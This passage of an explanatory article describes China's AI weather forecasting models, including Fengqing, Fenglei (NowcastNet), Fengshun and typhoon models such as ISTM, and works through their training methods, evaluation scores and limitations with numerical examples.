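Errors also accumulate from step to step. Suppose each step adds a new error of 0.05 degrees and enlarges the existing error by 5 per cent. After *n* steps the total is 1.05ⁿ − 1 degrees, which is 0.2 after one day (four steps), 1.7 after five days and 6.0 after ten. If existing errors didn't grow, the total after ten days would be only 2 degrees. Real errors level off once the forecast is no closer to the actual weather than a random day from the same season.

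Errors also grow in physics-based forecasts, but a network trained only on single steps from reanalysis data has the added difficulty of working from its own slightly unrealistic output, which was not in its training data. According to Bi and Dai, Fengqing's developers reduced the accumulated error by training it for several lead times. In the common form of this method, the network runs several steps in a row during training, and the loss includes the error at each step. The drawback is that forecasts become smoother, because the range of outcomes is wider at longer lead times.

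### What changed in version 1.5

The first version of Fengqing did not predict rain. It produced nine types of forecast, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Two AI-powered echo forecasting systems arrive at the China Meteorological Administration*. CMA's guide lists nine basic quantities, with rain as an optional addition. CMA introduced six-hour rainfall totals in version 1.5. In December 2025, it announced that Fengqing had gained 11 quantities, including precipitation and solar radiation (CGTN, 2025). In slides from the same month, CMA described three changes to how version 1.5 learns.

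One is a physical constraint based on a Hamiltonian, a formula for the total energy of a system. The energy of a closed system stays constant, so a forecast in which energy appears or vanishes without a cause must be wrong. In a simple form, developers can add a penalty to the loss:

*L*_total = *L* + *λ* · (*E*_forecast − *E*_actual)²

where *E* is the energy and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. Meteorologists call such a constraint soft, because the network can still break it at a cost. A hard constraint would make violations impossible. A soft one suits the atmosphere, which is not a closed system: it gains energy from the sun and loses it to space. Bi and Dai describe an energy-conservation loss in the original model of 2024, so version 1.5 seems to develop an existing idea.

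An energy penalty can counteract some of the smoothing. Suppose one of nine grid cells has a wind of 30 metres per second and the rest are calm. If the position of the gale is unknown, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 3.3 metres per second everywhere. The energy of the wind depends on the square of its speed, so the real weather has 30² = 900 units and the forecast only 9 × 3.3², or about 100. The penalty would count this loss against the forecast. But a forecast of 10 metres per second in all nine cells would also have 900 units, so a forecast can have the right total energy and still miss the gale.

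CMA also linked the predictions of rain, cloud and sunshine. A model that predicts them separately can forecast heavy rain under a clear sky. Thick cloud brings rain and blocks sunlight, so a network that learns the three together can use that relationship.

The remaining change gives hazardous areas three or five times the normal weight in the loss. To see the effect, suppose that a situation leads to 100 millimetres of rain one time in ten and 10 millimetres the other nine times. With equal weights, the forecast with the lowest loss is the mean, 19 millimetres. If the 100-millimetre outcome counts five times as much, the best forecast becomes

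(5 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10) / (5 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 42 millimetres

This is closer to the dangerous outcome, but too high nine times out of ten. Heavier weights thus reduce missed events but cause more false alarms. The weights can't make up for a lack of examples, which is the problem with record-breaking weather.

### How Fengqing compares with the European model

The main published test of Fengqing is *Performance Evaluation on Operational Application* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in the Chinese journal *Meteorological Monthly* in May. It compares Fengqing's forecasts for 2024 with those of ECMWF's physics-based system, IFS, over China and the surrounding region. Eight of the twelve authors work at the National Meteorological Centre and four at Tsinghua, the two institutions that built Fengqing. The evaluation is therefore not independent, though it does report weaknesses.

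Fengqing's forecasts of the large-scale weather pattern stayed useful for more than ten days. This result is based on its forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly 5.5 km above sea level. Maps of this height show the large highs and lows that steer smaller weather systems.

Temperature errors near the ground and about 1.5 km up were also lower than ECMWF's, by as much as 37.66 per cent. This is the largest improvement that the researchers found, so the typical one is smaller. They used the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, which favours smooth forecasts. Suppose that a forecast's departures from normal are as large as the real ones on average, and that the correlation between the two is *r*. Multiplying all the predicted departures by *r* makes the forecast smoother without adding any information, yet it reduces the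 error by a factor of

√((1 + *r*) / 2)

This kind of smoothing reduces the error by 11 per cent when the correlation is 0.6, and by no more than 29 per cent even as the correlation approaches zero. So if ECMWF's forecasts had realistic variability, smoothing can't explain all of the best result. The rest could come from real skill or from systematic errors in ECMWF's temperatures. Li and colleagues say that Fengqing needs a better "activity level" (more realistic variability) at longer lead times, so some smoothing is certainly present.

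For rainstorms, the researchers used the threat score, which is the number of hits (correctly forecast rainstorms) divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. It ignores the many times a model correctly predicts no rainstorm, since these would make almost any forecast look good. Fengqing's score was 43.53 per cent higher than ECMWF's for forecasts three to seven days ahead. This improvement is relative, so its practical value depends on how high ECMWF's score was. The invented counts below are for 100 rainstorms.

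| Invented model | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Threat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20 / 200 = 0.100 |
| B | 28 | 72 | 95 | 28 / 195 = 0.144 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 179 | 40 / 279 = 0.143 |

Model B scores about 44 per cent higher than model A, but it catches only eight more storms and still misses 72. Model C scores almost the same as B, but with more hits and nearly twice as many false alarms. That difference would matter a lot to a government deciding whether to evacuate a valley, which would need the counts of hits, misses and false alarms as well as the score.

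A model that smooths its forecasts can still score higher for heavy rain because, several days ahead, the rain's position can matter more than its exact intensity. Li and colleagues found smaller errors in the position of typhoon rain and of the Meiyu front, a long band of early-summer rain over eastern China. CMA was more modest when it announced version 1.5, describing Fengqing's threat scores for precipitation over ten days as comparable to those of physics-based models.

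The first version of Fengqing did not predict rain, so the rainfall results must come from a later version or a separate calculation. If the researchers ran a later version on 2024 weather, the test was easier than live forecasting, because the developers could already have known how that year's storms turned out when they adjusted the model.

Fengqing's clearest weakness was that its forecasts of typhoon intensity were systematically too low. CMA and its partners also try to address this with separate typhoon models. Fengqing's forecasts of typhoon tracks were better than ECMWF's, but *Preliminary Evaluation the Operational Application Effect of "Fengqing"* (Li, Gong and Cao, 2026), a conference abstract on the same evaluation, calls them only "marginally superior".

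There is a little evidence from outside China. Ruben Wamuni, a meteorologist at Papua New Guinea's weather service, told Liu that during Cyclone Maila the AI model accurately captured how the wind over Port Moresby strengthened and later weakened, as well as the peak rainfall. His account covers one storm and gives no measured errors.

### The ensemble version

An ensemble, or set of forecasts, can avoid smoothing. If a storm could strike any of four places, different forecasts in the set can show it at full strength in each place, while a single forecast would spread weak rain over all four. CMA's ensemble version of Fengqing passed its operational review in October 2026, according to *Fengqing AI Global Ensemble Forecasting System Passes Review* (Zhao Guangli, 2026). The National Meteorological Centre led its development, with partners including an AI institute in Xiong'an and the computer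 maker Sugon.

The developers tested the ensemble on data from January 2025 to August 2026 not used in training. The average of its forecasts stayed useful for 11.0 days, compared with the 10.5 days Bi and Dai reported for the original model. The improvement may come from the averaging itself, which removes details the forecasts disagree on. This also makes the average smooth, so the individual forecasts are more informative about dangerous weather.

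A better test of an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures both its accuracy and its spread. For a set of forecasts *p*ᵢ and an outcome *x*, it is

CRPS = average of |*p*ᵢ − *x*| − ½ · average of |*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ|

and lower is better. Suppose four forecasts give 10, 20, 30 and 40 millimetres of rain, and 30 millimetres falls. Their average distance from the outcome is 10. The average difference between forecasts, over all 16 pairings including each forecast with itself, is 12.5, so the score is 10 − 6.25 = 3.75. Four identical forecasts of 25 millimetres would score 5, although their average is the same. The formula thus gives credit for a spread that reflects real uncertainty.

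Zhao Guangli reports that Fengqing's ensemble performed well on CRPS and on the ratio of spread to error, and that on some measures it beat both ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and the ensemble version of AIFS, ECMWF's AI model. East Money's *Fengqing AI Global Ensemble Forecasting System V1.0 Enters Operation* (2026) reports a broader claim by the National Supercomputing Internet, which helped to develop the system, that Fengqing outperformed ECMWF's AI ensemble overall. No one has published a full set of scores to support the broader claim, so the narrower one is safer.

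The accounts also differ on whether the ensemble is in use. Zhao Guangli wrote on 16 October that it met the conditions for operational use. A day later, ITHome's *China's First Fully Self-Controlled AI Ensemble Forecasting System Enters Operation* (2026) described it as already part of China's national forecasting. None of these articles mentions MAZU, so foreign users may still have only the single forecast.

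### Looking inside the network

Sixth Tone notes that it is not always clear how AI models arrive at their predictions. Anyone who downloads Fengqing can inspect its 3 billion parameters, but each one contributes to many predictions, and none represents a particular physical process such as condensation or friction. In a physics-based model, each part of the program represents a known process. If the model predicts a storm that never forms, its developers can check how much each process warmed or moistened the air, change one, and run the forecast again.

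Bi and Dai suggest a partial remedy for networks that use attention, a mechanism that calculates weights for how strongly information from one place should influence another. Developers can turn these weights into a map. For a forecast of heavy rain, the map might show that the network drew mainly on a low-pressure system upstream. This gives a forecaster a clue, but information also passes through the network by other routes, so the map doesn't fully explain the forecast. Bi and Dai also describe the changes in Fengqing's compressed patterns as physically interpretable, but they give no example of a forecast explained this way.

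Researchers can also test whether a network responds to changes as the real atmosphere would. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, did this with FuXi, the forecasting model behind FuXi Weather. FuXi resembles Fengqing in its 0.25-degree grid, 13 pressure levels and 39 years of training data. For each of 12 typhoons from 2020 to 2023, the researchers looked for the small change in the starting state that would alter the forecast most after five days. In symbols, they searched for the change *d* that maximises

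‖*M*(*x* + *d*) − *M*(*x*)‖, with ‖*d*‖ ≤ *δ*

where *M* is the five-day forecast, *x* the original starting state and *δ* the largest change allowed. The double bars measure the size of a difference by its energy. This search is very expensive with a physics-based model, but a neural network's software can calculate efficiently how its output depends on every input.

The researchers then made the same changes to the starting state of a physics-based model, WRF. The changes grew rapidly in both models, and faster than random changes did. If FuXi had learned only accidental patterns in its training data, there would be no reason to expect those changes to grow in WRF as well. Conditions far from the typhoons affected the five-day forecast more than the storms themselves did, which makes physical sense because large-scale winds steer a typhoon.

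The test left out humidity, because AI models still have difficulty with moist processes, and it left out surface conditions. It therefore provides little evidence about how well Fengqing handles heavy rain. Pu and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether AI models are physically consistent. A network that responds realistically in general can still get a particular forecast wrong, so when Fengqing and CMA's physics-based model disagree, forecasters still have to use observations and experience to judge which to trust.

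### The gaps that CMA's experts acknowledge

Bi and Dai write that AI models generally underestimate the intensity of extreme events, and that their forecasts drift towards average conditions as lead time increases. They attribute these problems to the small number of extreme examples and the models' poor representation of cause and effect. Liu reports that Pan Jinjun, CMA's chief engineer, also mentioned the shortage of examples and said AI models must become more reliable before forecasters can fully trust them in daily operations.

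Fengqing's accuracy may also vary by region, which is an important concern for MAZU. Bi and Dai warn that forecast errors are significantly larger where observations are sparse, and that a model tuned for one region may do worse in another. They propose training methods that need less data and models that adapt to different climates. Li and colleagues tested Fengqing over China and its neighbours, but not over Djibouti, Ethiopia, Jordan or the Solomon Islands. The ensemble's score of 11.0 days is a global figure, so forecasts could still be poor in any of these countries.

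## Forecasts for the next hours and for weeks ahead

Fengqing covers the coming days. CMA has two other AI models, Fenglei for the next few hours and Fengshun for roughly 15 to 60 days ahead. It launched all three as a series on 18 June 2024, according to slides by the China Meteorological Administration (2025).

Forecasts for the next few hours and for weeks ahead come from separate models because different information is useful at each range. A thunderstorm may last less than an hour, so the best guide to the next hour or two is where the rain is now and how it is moving. A global model with 25 km grid cells can't represent a single storm, and weather centres need hours to prepare each new global forecast.

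Beyond about two weeks, today's highs and lows are little help in forecasting, because small errors in the starting state have grown too large. Slow influences such as ocean temperature and soil moisture remain useful because they can make a wet week more likely, though they can't show which day will be wet. In the tropics, these influences include the Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO), a region of heavy cloud and rain that travels eastward around the globe in one to two months. Forecasting two to six weeks ahead is especially difficult, since the starting state has lost most of its value and the slow influences are still weak. *Meet the Challenge of Predictability Desert*, a post about an AI model for this range, is named after this problem.

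### How Fenglei moves and reshapes the rain

Bi and Dai report that Fenglei is the operational version of NowcastNet, a model that passed CMA's review in July 2024 and was then renamed. Zhang, Long and colleagues at Tsinghua University, CMA and the University of California, Berkeley, described the original model in *Skilful nowcasting of extreme precipitation with NowcastNet* (2023).

NowcastNet uses data from weather radar, which sends out microwave pulses and measures the echoes from raindrops. Stronger echoes generally mean heavier rain. The model takes nine radar maps at ten-minute intervals and predicts the next 18, which cover three hours.

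A first neural network estimates how the rain is moving at each place and whether it is getting heavier or lighter. It then moves the rain and adjusts its intensity, one step at a time:

*x*(next) = *x*(now, moved by *v*) + *s*

Here *x* is the rain map, *v* the motion and *s* the growth or decay. Suppose a storm with 30 millimetres of rain per hour moves east at 40 km per hour and strengthens by 2 millimetres per hour at each step. After six steps, it is 40 km further east, with 42 millimetres of rain per hour. Older methods also move the rain, but they assume steady motion and lose accuracy quickly after the first hour. NowcastNet can change the motion and growth at every step, and it is trained to reduce errors over the whole forecast.

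This first network produces patterns about 20 km across. A second network adds detail at 1 to 2 km, using the radar maps, the first network's forecast and random numbers. During training, another network learns to distinguish the generated maps from real radar maps, and the second network is adjusted to make its maps harder to distinguish. Blurred rain is easy to recognise as false, so this training counteracts the smoothing. The developers also compare the heaviest rain within small patches, which avoids penalising the network for a downpour in slightly the wrong place.

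Different random numbers give different details, so the model can produce an ensemble of forecasts. These details are plausible rather than certain, so a sharp image of a storm over a village doesn't mean the village will get the rain. New storms are also hard to forecast, because radar detects little until rain has begun to form in the cloud.

### What the tests of NowcastNet found

Zhang and colleagues trained the model on US radar data from 2016 to 2020, then adapted it to China with data from September 2019 to March 2021. They tested it on US storms from 2021 and Chinese storms from April to June 2021. The Chinese test left out July and August, when northern China gets much of its heaviest rain.

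Sixty-two Chinese meteorologists compared NowcastNet's forecasts with those of pySTEPS, which projects the movement of existing rain, and two neural networks, DGMR and PredRNN. Each judged 15 cases of extreme rain without knowing which model had produced which forecast. When they could see the actual outcome, they ranked NowcastNet first in 75.8 per cent of US cases and 67.2 per cent of Chinese ones. When they couldn't, as in daily work, the shares were 71.9 and 64.4 per cent. Because every case involved extreme rain, these rankings don't show how often NowcastNet predicts a downpour on a day that stays dry.

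None of those competitors was a physics-based model. *Hybrid physics-AI outperforms numerical weather prediction for extreme precipitation nowcasting* (2024) compared NowcastNet with HRRR, an American physics-based model, on storms in the United States. NowcastNet located rain above 30 millimetres per hour more accurately, but at longer lead times it spread light rain over too wide an area, which made the exact location hard to identify.

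Bi and Dai give NowcastNet a threat score of 0.30 for rain above 16 millimetres per hour, which they call significantly better than conventional models. If misses and false alarms were equally common, that score could mean 30 hits, 35 misses and 35 false alarms. The model would then predict 46 per cent of heavy-rain events, and 54 per cent of its heavy-rain predictions would be wrong. Bi and Dai also call Fenglei the first deep-learning nowcasting model in formal operation anywhere, but Zhang and colleagues state that CMA was already using PredRNN.

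Three hours' notice of a cloudburst is enough to close a flooded underpass, clear a campsite in a dry riverbed or put rescue crews on standby. But CMA's warnings of violent storms in China came 48 minutes ahead on average in 2025, according to Huanqiu (2026), a Chinese news site. That was ten minutes more than in 2016–2020, though the gain isn't all due to Fenglei, since China's observing network also grew over the same period. The difference between a three-hour forecast and a 48-minute warning suggests that forecasters often wait for stronger evidence before they alert the public.

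### From echoes to rainfall amounts

In December 2025 CMA changed Fenglei's output from radar echoes to amounts of rain, CGTN reported. Until then, someone had to convert a predicted echo into rainfall before using it in a flood model. The usual conversion has the form

*Z* = *a* · *R*ᵇ

where *Z* is the strength of the echo, *R* the rainfall in millimetres per hour, and *a* and *b* depend on the sizes of the drops. A common formula uses *a* = 200 and *b* = 1.6. With these values, an echo of *Z* = 10,000 means 11.5 millimetres per hour. A formula for tropical rain, with *a* = 250 and *b* = 1.2, gives 21.6 millimetres for the same echo. A forecast could therefore get the echo exactly right and still be wrong by half about the water reaching the ground.

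A network can learn a more flexible conversion if its developers train it on rain gauge measurements. CGTN does not say whether CMA did this. The research version of NowcastNet already expressed its maps as rainfall, so predicting amounts is not new. The improvement depends on how good the new training data are.

Zhang Xiaowen, who leads the Fenglei team, said the model was markedly better than CMA's existing products for rain above 50 millimetres per hour, but he gave no scores (Zhao, 2025, *Growing AI role in weather forecasts*). He also said Fenglei accurately forecast a sudden storm in Beijing and an extreme rainstorm in Henan in June 2025, six months before CMA announced the upgrade.

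### Countries with little or no radar

NowcastNet can't run without live radar data, but Zhang and colleagues offer a method for places with few past observations. They train the model on a large foreign archive, then adjust it with the local data. During the adjustment, the network that moves the rain changes only a tenth as fast as the one that adds detail, because the physics of moving rain is much the same everywhere. This worked for China with 19 months of local data, though they came from a large radar network.

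A single radar also limits how far ahead the model can forecast. Suppose the radar measures rain reliably out to 200 km and a storm approaches at 50 km per hour. After entering that range, the storm takes four hours to reach the radar but only one hour to reach a town 150 km from the radar on the storm's side. Mountains can shorten the warning time further by blocking the beam.

Satellite images are the main alternative to radar. Kumar (2023), in *Skilful Precipitation Nowcasting Using NowcastNet*, ran NowcastNet on satellite images of Europe, including regions absent from its training data, and came third in a forecasting competition. Such a model can run without radar, but its developers still need rain measurements to train it.

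CMA's satellite centre and its partners have built a separate model for this purpose. According to Xinhua's Liu (2026), it uses two hours of infrared images from the FY-4A satellite to predict storm clouds over the next four hours at 15-minute intervals. Its forecasts cover about 20 million square kilometres in and around China, which leaves out MAZU's users in Africa. Because it predicts clouds rather than rainfall, it could be more useful for a district thunderstorm alert than for a flood warning on a single stream.

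Having a MAZU system evidently doesn't guarantee a working version of Fenglei. Mongolia received MAZU-Urban in July 2025, but the following spring Altansuvd Bold, an engineer at its weather service, said the country urgently needed AI nowcasting from satellite and radar data, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). CMA had begun leading a project to build on MAZU there in March.

### How Fengshun makes an ensemble

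Fengshun's developers at CMA and Fudan University say that it follows the design of FuXi-S2S, a published model for forecasts up to 42 days ahead. Their account, in ECMWF's *CMAandFDU*, explains how it works:

1. An encoder compresses the global weather of the two preceding days into a set of hidden features. It also receives the lead time, so that it can allow for errors growing with each step.
2. From the same data, the network estimates how uncertain these features are and how their errors vary together. The program draws random changes that fit this estimate.
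3. A decoder turns the changed features into the next day's weather. Each random draw gives a different forecast.

In simplified form, the change is

*h*′ = *h* + *w* · *z*

where *h* is the hidden features, *z* the random draw and *w* a set of weights learned in training. Fengshun thus varies the hidden features instead of the starting state. It learns from past weather which changes are realistic, and it can make many forecasts cheaply.

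FuXi-S2S's developers reported that its forecasts of the Madden-Julian Oscillation stayed useful for 36 days, compared with 30 for ECMWF's physics-based system. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) reports that FuXi-S2S also predicted the extreme rain behind Pakistan's 2022 floods earlier than ECMWF did. The Pakistan forecast is encouraging for MAZU, but a single flood can't show how often the model predicts floods that don't happen.

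Differences in ensemble size complicate comparisons with ECMWF. *Skillful Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Forecasting of Extreme Events with a Multi-Sphere Coupled Probabilistic Model* (2025) used past forecasts with 11 members from ECMWF and 51 from FuXi-S2S. For a perfectly calibrated ensemble of *M* members, the expected CRPS is 1 + 1/*M* times that of an unlimited ensemble. An 11-member ensemble would therefore score about 7 per cent worse than a 51-member one even if the two models were equally good, unless the researchers corrected for the difference.

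ECMWF's physics-based forecasts also improve greatly when researchers remove systematic errors, which obscure useful information in the raw forecasts. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) compared the corrected forecasts with those of FuXi-S2S for 2017 to 2021. The corrected forecasts were better in at least 99 per cent of grid cells for temperature and at least 97 per cent for rain.

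### Fengshun in a live contest

ECMWF now runs a contest, the AI Weather Quest, in which teams submit forecasts before the weather happens, so no one can adjust a model to fit a known outcome. For each place, the teams give the chance that a coming week will fall into each fifth of the historical range, from coldest to warmest or driest to wettest. The two target weeks begin about 19 and 26 days ahead.

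The organisers compare each forecast with one that always gives every fifth a 20 per cent chance:

skill = 1 − error of the forecast / error of the 20 per cent forecast

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual cumulative probabilities. Suppose a team gives the five categories, from driest to wettest, chances of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent. If the week falls in the wettest fifth, the error is 0.765, compared with 1.2 for the forecast that gives each category 20 per cent, and the skill is 0.36. If it falls in the driest fifth, the skill is −0.47.

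The CMA and Fudan team finished second among the 13 teams eligible for the overall ranking in the September to November 2025 round, according to ECMWF's *SON Awards presentation* (2025). The team entered three models and described the score of the basic Fengshun as relatively limited. Its other two entries did better. One blended several AI models and did best for the later week, while the other added ECMWF's physics-based forecasts to the blend and did best for the earlier week. The winning team, led by researchers at Microsoft, also used AI to correct ECMWF's forecasts. AI models outperformed physics-based ones on average in this round, but the best results came partly from combining the two.

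Even the winners have little skill at this range. In a test on 2024 data, one of their models scored 0.19 for temperature and only 0.04 for rain in the earlier week. Fengshun's developers acknowledge that their rainfall forecasts are blurred. They also had to start from ERA5 data that arrived six days late, so a forecast for day 19 had to predict about 25 days ahead of the data.

In China's 2025 flood season, Fengshun had correctly predicted July's northern rain belt by the end of June, but it did worse than physics-based models for August, said Lu Bo, one of the team's leaders, in Zhao's article. Forecasts further ahead are doubtful over land. *FengWu-W2S*, a 2024 study of another Chinese AI model, found that the model's temperature forecasts for weeks five and six were generally worse than historical averages over land but still had some skill over the tropical oceans.

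Small shifts in probability can still justify cheap preparations. If moving relief supplies early costs $10,000 and saves $40,000 when a very wet week follows, it pays on average once the chance of such a week exceeds 25 per cent. A reliable forecast that raises the chance from 20 to 30 per cent would therefore justify moving the supplies, but not evacuating a town. Athula Kumara Karunanayake, the head of Sri Lanka's weather service, told China Daily that MAZU's monthly and seasonal predictions would be valuable for farming, fisheries and water management, where managers often have weeks to adjust.

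### Where the one-thousandth figure comes from

Sixth Tone reported that forecasts 15 to 60 days ahead used a thousandth of the usual computing resources. This figure most likely comes from a claim about FuXi-S2S, which Xinmin Weekly (2024), a Shanghai magazine, reported was a thousand times faster than leading international models. The same article gives the factor of 10,000 for Pangu-Weather that Sixth Tone also reported. China Daily said the first FuXi model of this kind forecasts 15 to 60 days ahead, although Fudan University gave its range as 42 days.

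If this is the source, a claim about speed has become a claim about cost. The two can differ widely because cost also depends on the number of processors and the price of each. If an AI model takes one hour on one processor and a conventional model takes one hour on 1,000 similar processors, they are equally fast, but the AI model does a thousandth of the computing. If the AI model instead finishes in 3.6 seconds, it is 1,000 times faster and does a millionth of the computing.

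The models also differ in how much they compute. FuXi-S2S uses a 1.5-degree grid, on which a single cell is larger than Djibouti. The China Meteorological Administration's physics-based system for this range calculates the ocean on a 0.25-degree grid with 50 layers, according to the agency's *CMA-CPSV3*. That grid has 36 times as many points per layer as the FuXi-S2S grid.

The speed factor almost certainly leaves out training. Qi Yuan, director of the Shanghai academy that helped develop FuXi, told Xinmin Weekly that such models must first learn from past data and can then forecast in minutes or seconds on small computers. The speed comparison concerns this second stage, which fits Niu's remark that most of the savings come from routine forecasts. It also leaves out the computing needed to produce ERA5 and the starting analysis.

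Forecasters in Kenya at ICPAC, the climate centre for a region that includes Djibouti and Ethiopia, ran ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, on a rented graphics processor for the 2025 contest and published their costs. An ensemble of 50 forecasts took seven hours and cost about $40, plus $15 a week for storage. ECMWF singled out the team for its temperature and pressure forecasts. The team's rainfall scores ranged from −1.0 to −1.45, meaning the errors were at least twice those of a forecast that gave every outcome the same chance.

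## Typhoons and local weather

Sri Lanka's new MAZU system is due to cover tropical cyclones, among other hazards. These storms also strike the Solomon Islands, Pakistan and, occasionally, Djibouti. Meteorologists call them typhoons in the north-west Pacific and hurricanes in the Atlantic. A useful forecast gives a storm's track, the path of its centre, and its intensity, usually the strongest sustained wind near the centre. Global AI models predict tracks well but underestimate intensity, and for much the same reason they lose detail over mountains and coasts.

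Niu Zeyi, whom Sixth Tone interviewed about MAZU, works on these problems at CMA's Shanghai Typhoon Institute. His group first used an AI model to guide a physics-based one. The group then built one AI model that adds detail to coarse forecasts and another that forecasts weather over much of Asia on a finer grid.

### Why AI models make typhoons too weak

A cyclone moves mostly with the winds around it. These winds belong to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, which even a coarse grid can represent. In an extreme example, Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, forecast Hurricane Fiona of 2022 on a grid with cells about 300 km wide. They used a version of NeuralGCM, a model that combines physical equations with a neural network. The predicted storm closely followed the real track, but its central pressure was between 976 and 990 hectopascals, while the real storm's was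 around 930 to 935. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so the predicted hurricane was far too weak.

A cyclone's intensity depends on its core, where the strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye. Suppose the winds at five points across this ring, 5 km apart, are 20, 40, 60, 40 and 20 metres per second. The wind in a 25 km grid cell that covers all five points averages 36 metres per second. In a 10 km cell that covers the strongest point and one neighbour, it averages 50. Wind pressure on a building rises with the square of the speed, so a forecast of 36 instead of 60 metres per second understates the pressure by 64 per cent.

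Most global AI models learn from ERA5, in which storms are already too weak. The smoothing effect of training then weakens them further. Fengqing also underestimates typhoon strength.

Niu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning (ML)–Physics Fusion Model Outperforms Both Physics-Only and ML-Only Models*, compared track and intensity forecasts for the 2024 typhoon season. Five days ahead, the group's physics-based Shanghai Typhoon Model (SHTM) had an average track error of 501 km, compared with 297 km for the AI model FuXi and 239 km for ECMWF's AIFS. The physics-based models did better on intensity, with average errors of around 10 metres per second for HRES and 7.5 for SHTM, compared with around 15 for FuXi.

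### Mountains and coasts

Sixth Tone also reports that local weather in complex terrain remains difficult to forecast. If a 25 km cell is half coastal plain at sea level and half mountains 1,500 metres high, the model gives the whole cell a height of 750 metres. Air typically cools by about 6.5 degrees per kilometre of height, so the forecast is about 5 degrees too cold for the coast and 5 degrees too warm for the mountains. Forecasters can correct this kind of error fairly easily because the heights don't change.

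Rain is harder to correct. Moist air rises over the slopes that face the wind, cools, and drops much of its rain there, while the far side may stay dry. If half the cell gets 100 millimetres and the other half 20, the average is 60, which could hide a flood on the wet side. The wet side also changes with the wind direction, so a fixed correction won't work.

Finer grids reduce these errors but need much more computing. A physics-based model with a third of the grid spacing has nine times as many cells in each layer and usually needs time steps a third as long, so it takes about 27 times as much computing. Weather services therefore run fine grids over a limited area and use a global model for the weather at its edges. These regional models can still be wrong when the global model has errors in the large-scale winds.

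### Guiding a physics-based model with AI

Niu's group used a technique called spectral nudging to combine FuXi's tracks with SHTM's stronger storms. As SHTM calculates the weather, the program repeatedly pulls its large-scale winds and temperatures towards FuXi's forecast. Niu (2025), in *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting*, gives the formula:

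*F*_nudged = *F*_regional + *ω* · [*F*_AI − *F*_regional]_LS

*F* is a quantity such as the wind, *F*_regional is its value in SHTM, and *F*_AI is FuXi's value for the same place and time. The factor *ω*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the AI forecast adjusts the regional one. LS stands for "large scale". The program separates the difference between the two forecasts into waves of different lengths and keeps only those longer than about 1,000 km.

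Suppose that SHTM has a wind of 40 metres per second at some point, made up of 10 from the large-scale flow and 30 from the typhoon itself. FuXi has a large-scale flow of 16. With *ω* = 0.5, the new value is

40 + 0.5 × (16 − 10) = 43 metres per second

The typhoon's own wind of 30 metres per second stays the same, no matter how weak the storm is in FuXi. In practice the program makes many small corrections. Niu set the strength of these corrections so that, without other influences, the large-scale difference would shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every six hours. A difference of 6 metres per second would fall to 2.2 after six hours and 0.8 after twelve.

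Niu left humidity and the lowest 1.5 km of the atmosphere entirely to SHTM. Nudging humidity would weaken the storm, and FuXi has too few levels in the lowest 1.5 km to be a good guide there. FuXi doesn't forecast the temperature of the sea surface, which supplies a typhoon's energy, so he took that from ECMWF.

The group tested the combined model on all 26 tropical cyclones of the 2024 season in the north-west Pacific. Compared with FuXi alone, it had these advantages:

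| Lead time | Reduction in track error | Reduction in intensity error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 16.5% | 59.7% |
| 5 days | 5.2% | 47.6% |

The combined model improved greatly on FuXi's intensity forecasts because FuXi's were poor. Its intensity errors, at about 7.5 metres per second, were similar to those of SHTM alone, so nudging improved SHTM's track forecasts without making its intensity forecasts much worse. Niu and colleagues also found that FuXi occasionally had very large track errors for storms that stayed at sea, and that the combined model had far fewer. The five-day results are less certain than the others because they come from only 35 forecasts.

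Forecasts of Super Typhoon Yagi starting from 3 September 2024 show how a more accurate track can also improve the intensity forecast. SHTM alone placed the storm too far north and over land, where the simulated storm weakened. The combined model correctly kept it over the sea, so its intensity forecast was more accurate after the third day. It was also much better at predicting where more than 100 and more than 250 millimetres of rain would fall on the fifth day.

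The group reran the forecast on a 3 km grid instead of 9 km, with 4.8 million points in each layer, about seven times as many. The track hardly changed, because FuXi still controlled the large-scale winds, but the wind speeds were closer to those observed. This is encouraging for finer grids, though it is a single forecast of one storm.

In 2025 the group replaced FuXi with AIFS. A five-day forecast with the combined model still took about 66 minutes on 2,240 processor cores, far more computing power than most of MAZU's users have.

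### Adding detail with ISTM

The group's next model, the Intelligent Shanghai Typhoon Model (ISTM), imitates the combined model with much less computation. It is a downscaling model, which takes a forecast on a coarse grid and estimates the weather on a finer one. Niu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Intelligent Shanghai Typhoon Model (ISTM)* that the model produces a detailed five-day forecast in three minutes on one graphics processor, once the coarse forecast is available.

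To train it, the researchers needed fine-scale examples of past typhoons. They ran SHTM for 2021 to 2024, nudged it towards ERA5, and assimilated records of each storm's pressure, wind and size. This produced a reanalysis with a 9 km grid, called HiRes. In a later version, the average error in typhoon intensity was 4.87 metres per second, compared with 8.97 in ERA5, though HiRes still makes the strongest storms too weak.

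ISTM works in two stages. A first network predicts the average of the fine-scale patterns that could go with a given coarse forecast. This average is too smooth, so a second network, called a diffusion model, supplies the missing detail. It starts with random noise and removes it step by step, using the coarse forecast and the first network's output as guides, until a realistic pattern remains. The program then adds the two:

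detailed forecast = average pattern + generated detail

As with NowcastNet, different noise gives different detail, so ISTM can make an ensemble.

In tests on data from September 2024, the second stage greatly improved forecasts of heavy rain echoes but slightly worsened those of the weakest echoes. The researchers then tried ISTM on real AIFS forecasts of two typhoons in the summer of 2025. For Typhoon Podul, it reproduced the storm's strengthening, which AIFS underestimated throughout, and kept roughly the same track. Two storms are too few to estimate ISTM's usual accuracy.

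ISTM also treats each moment of the forecast separately. It can't carry a rain band or a strengthening core from one step to the next, so it depends on AIFS for everything that changes over time. AIFS's moisture fields are smooth, and the rain bands that ISTM created from them were often disorganised in later tests.

### HITS, a regional AI model

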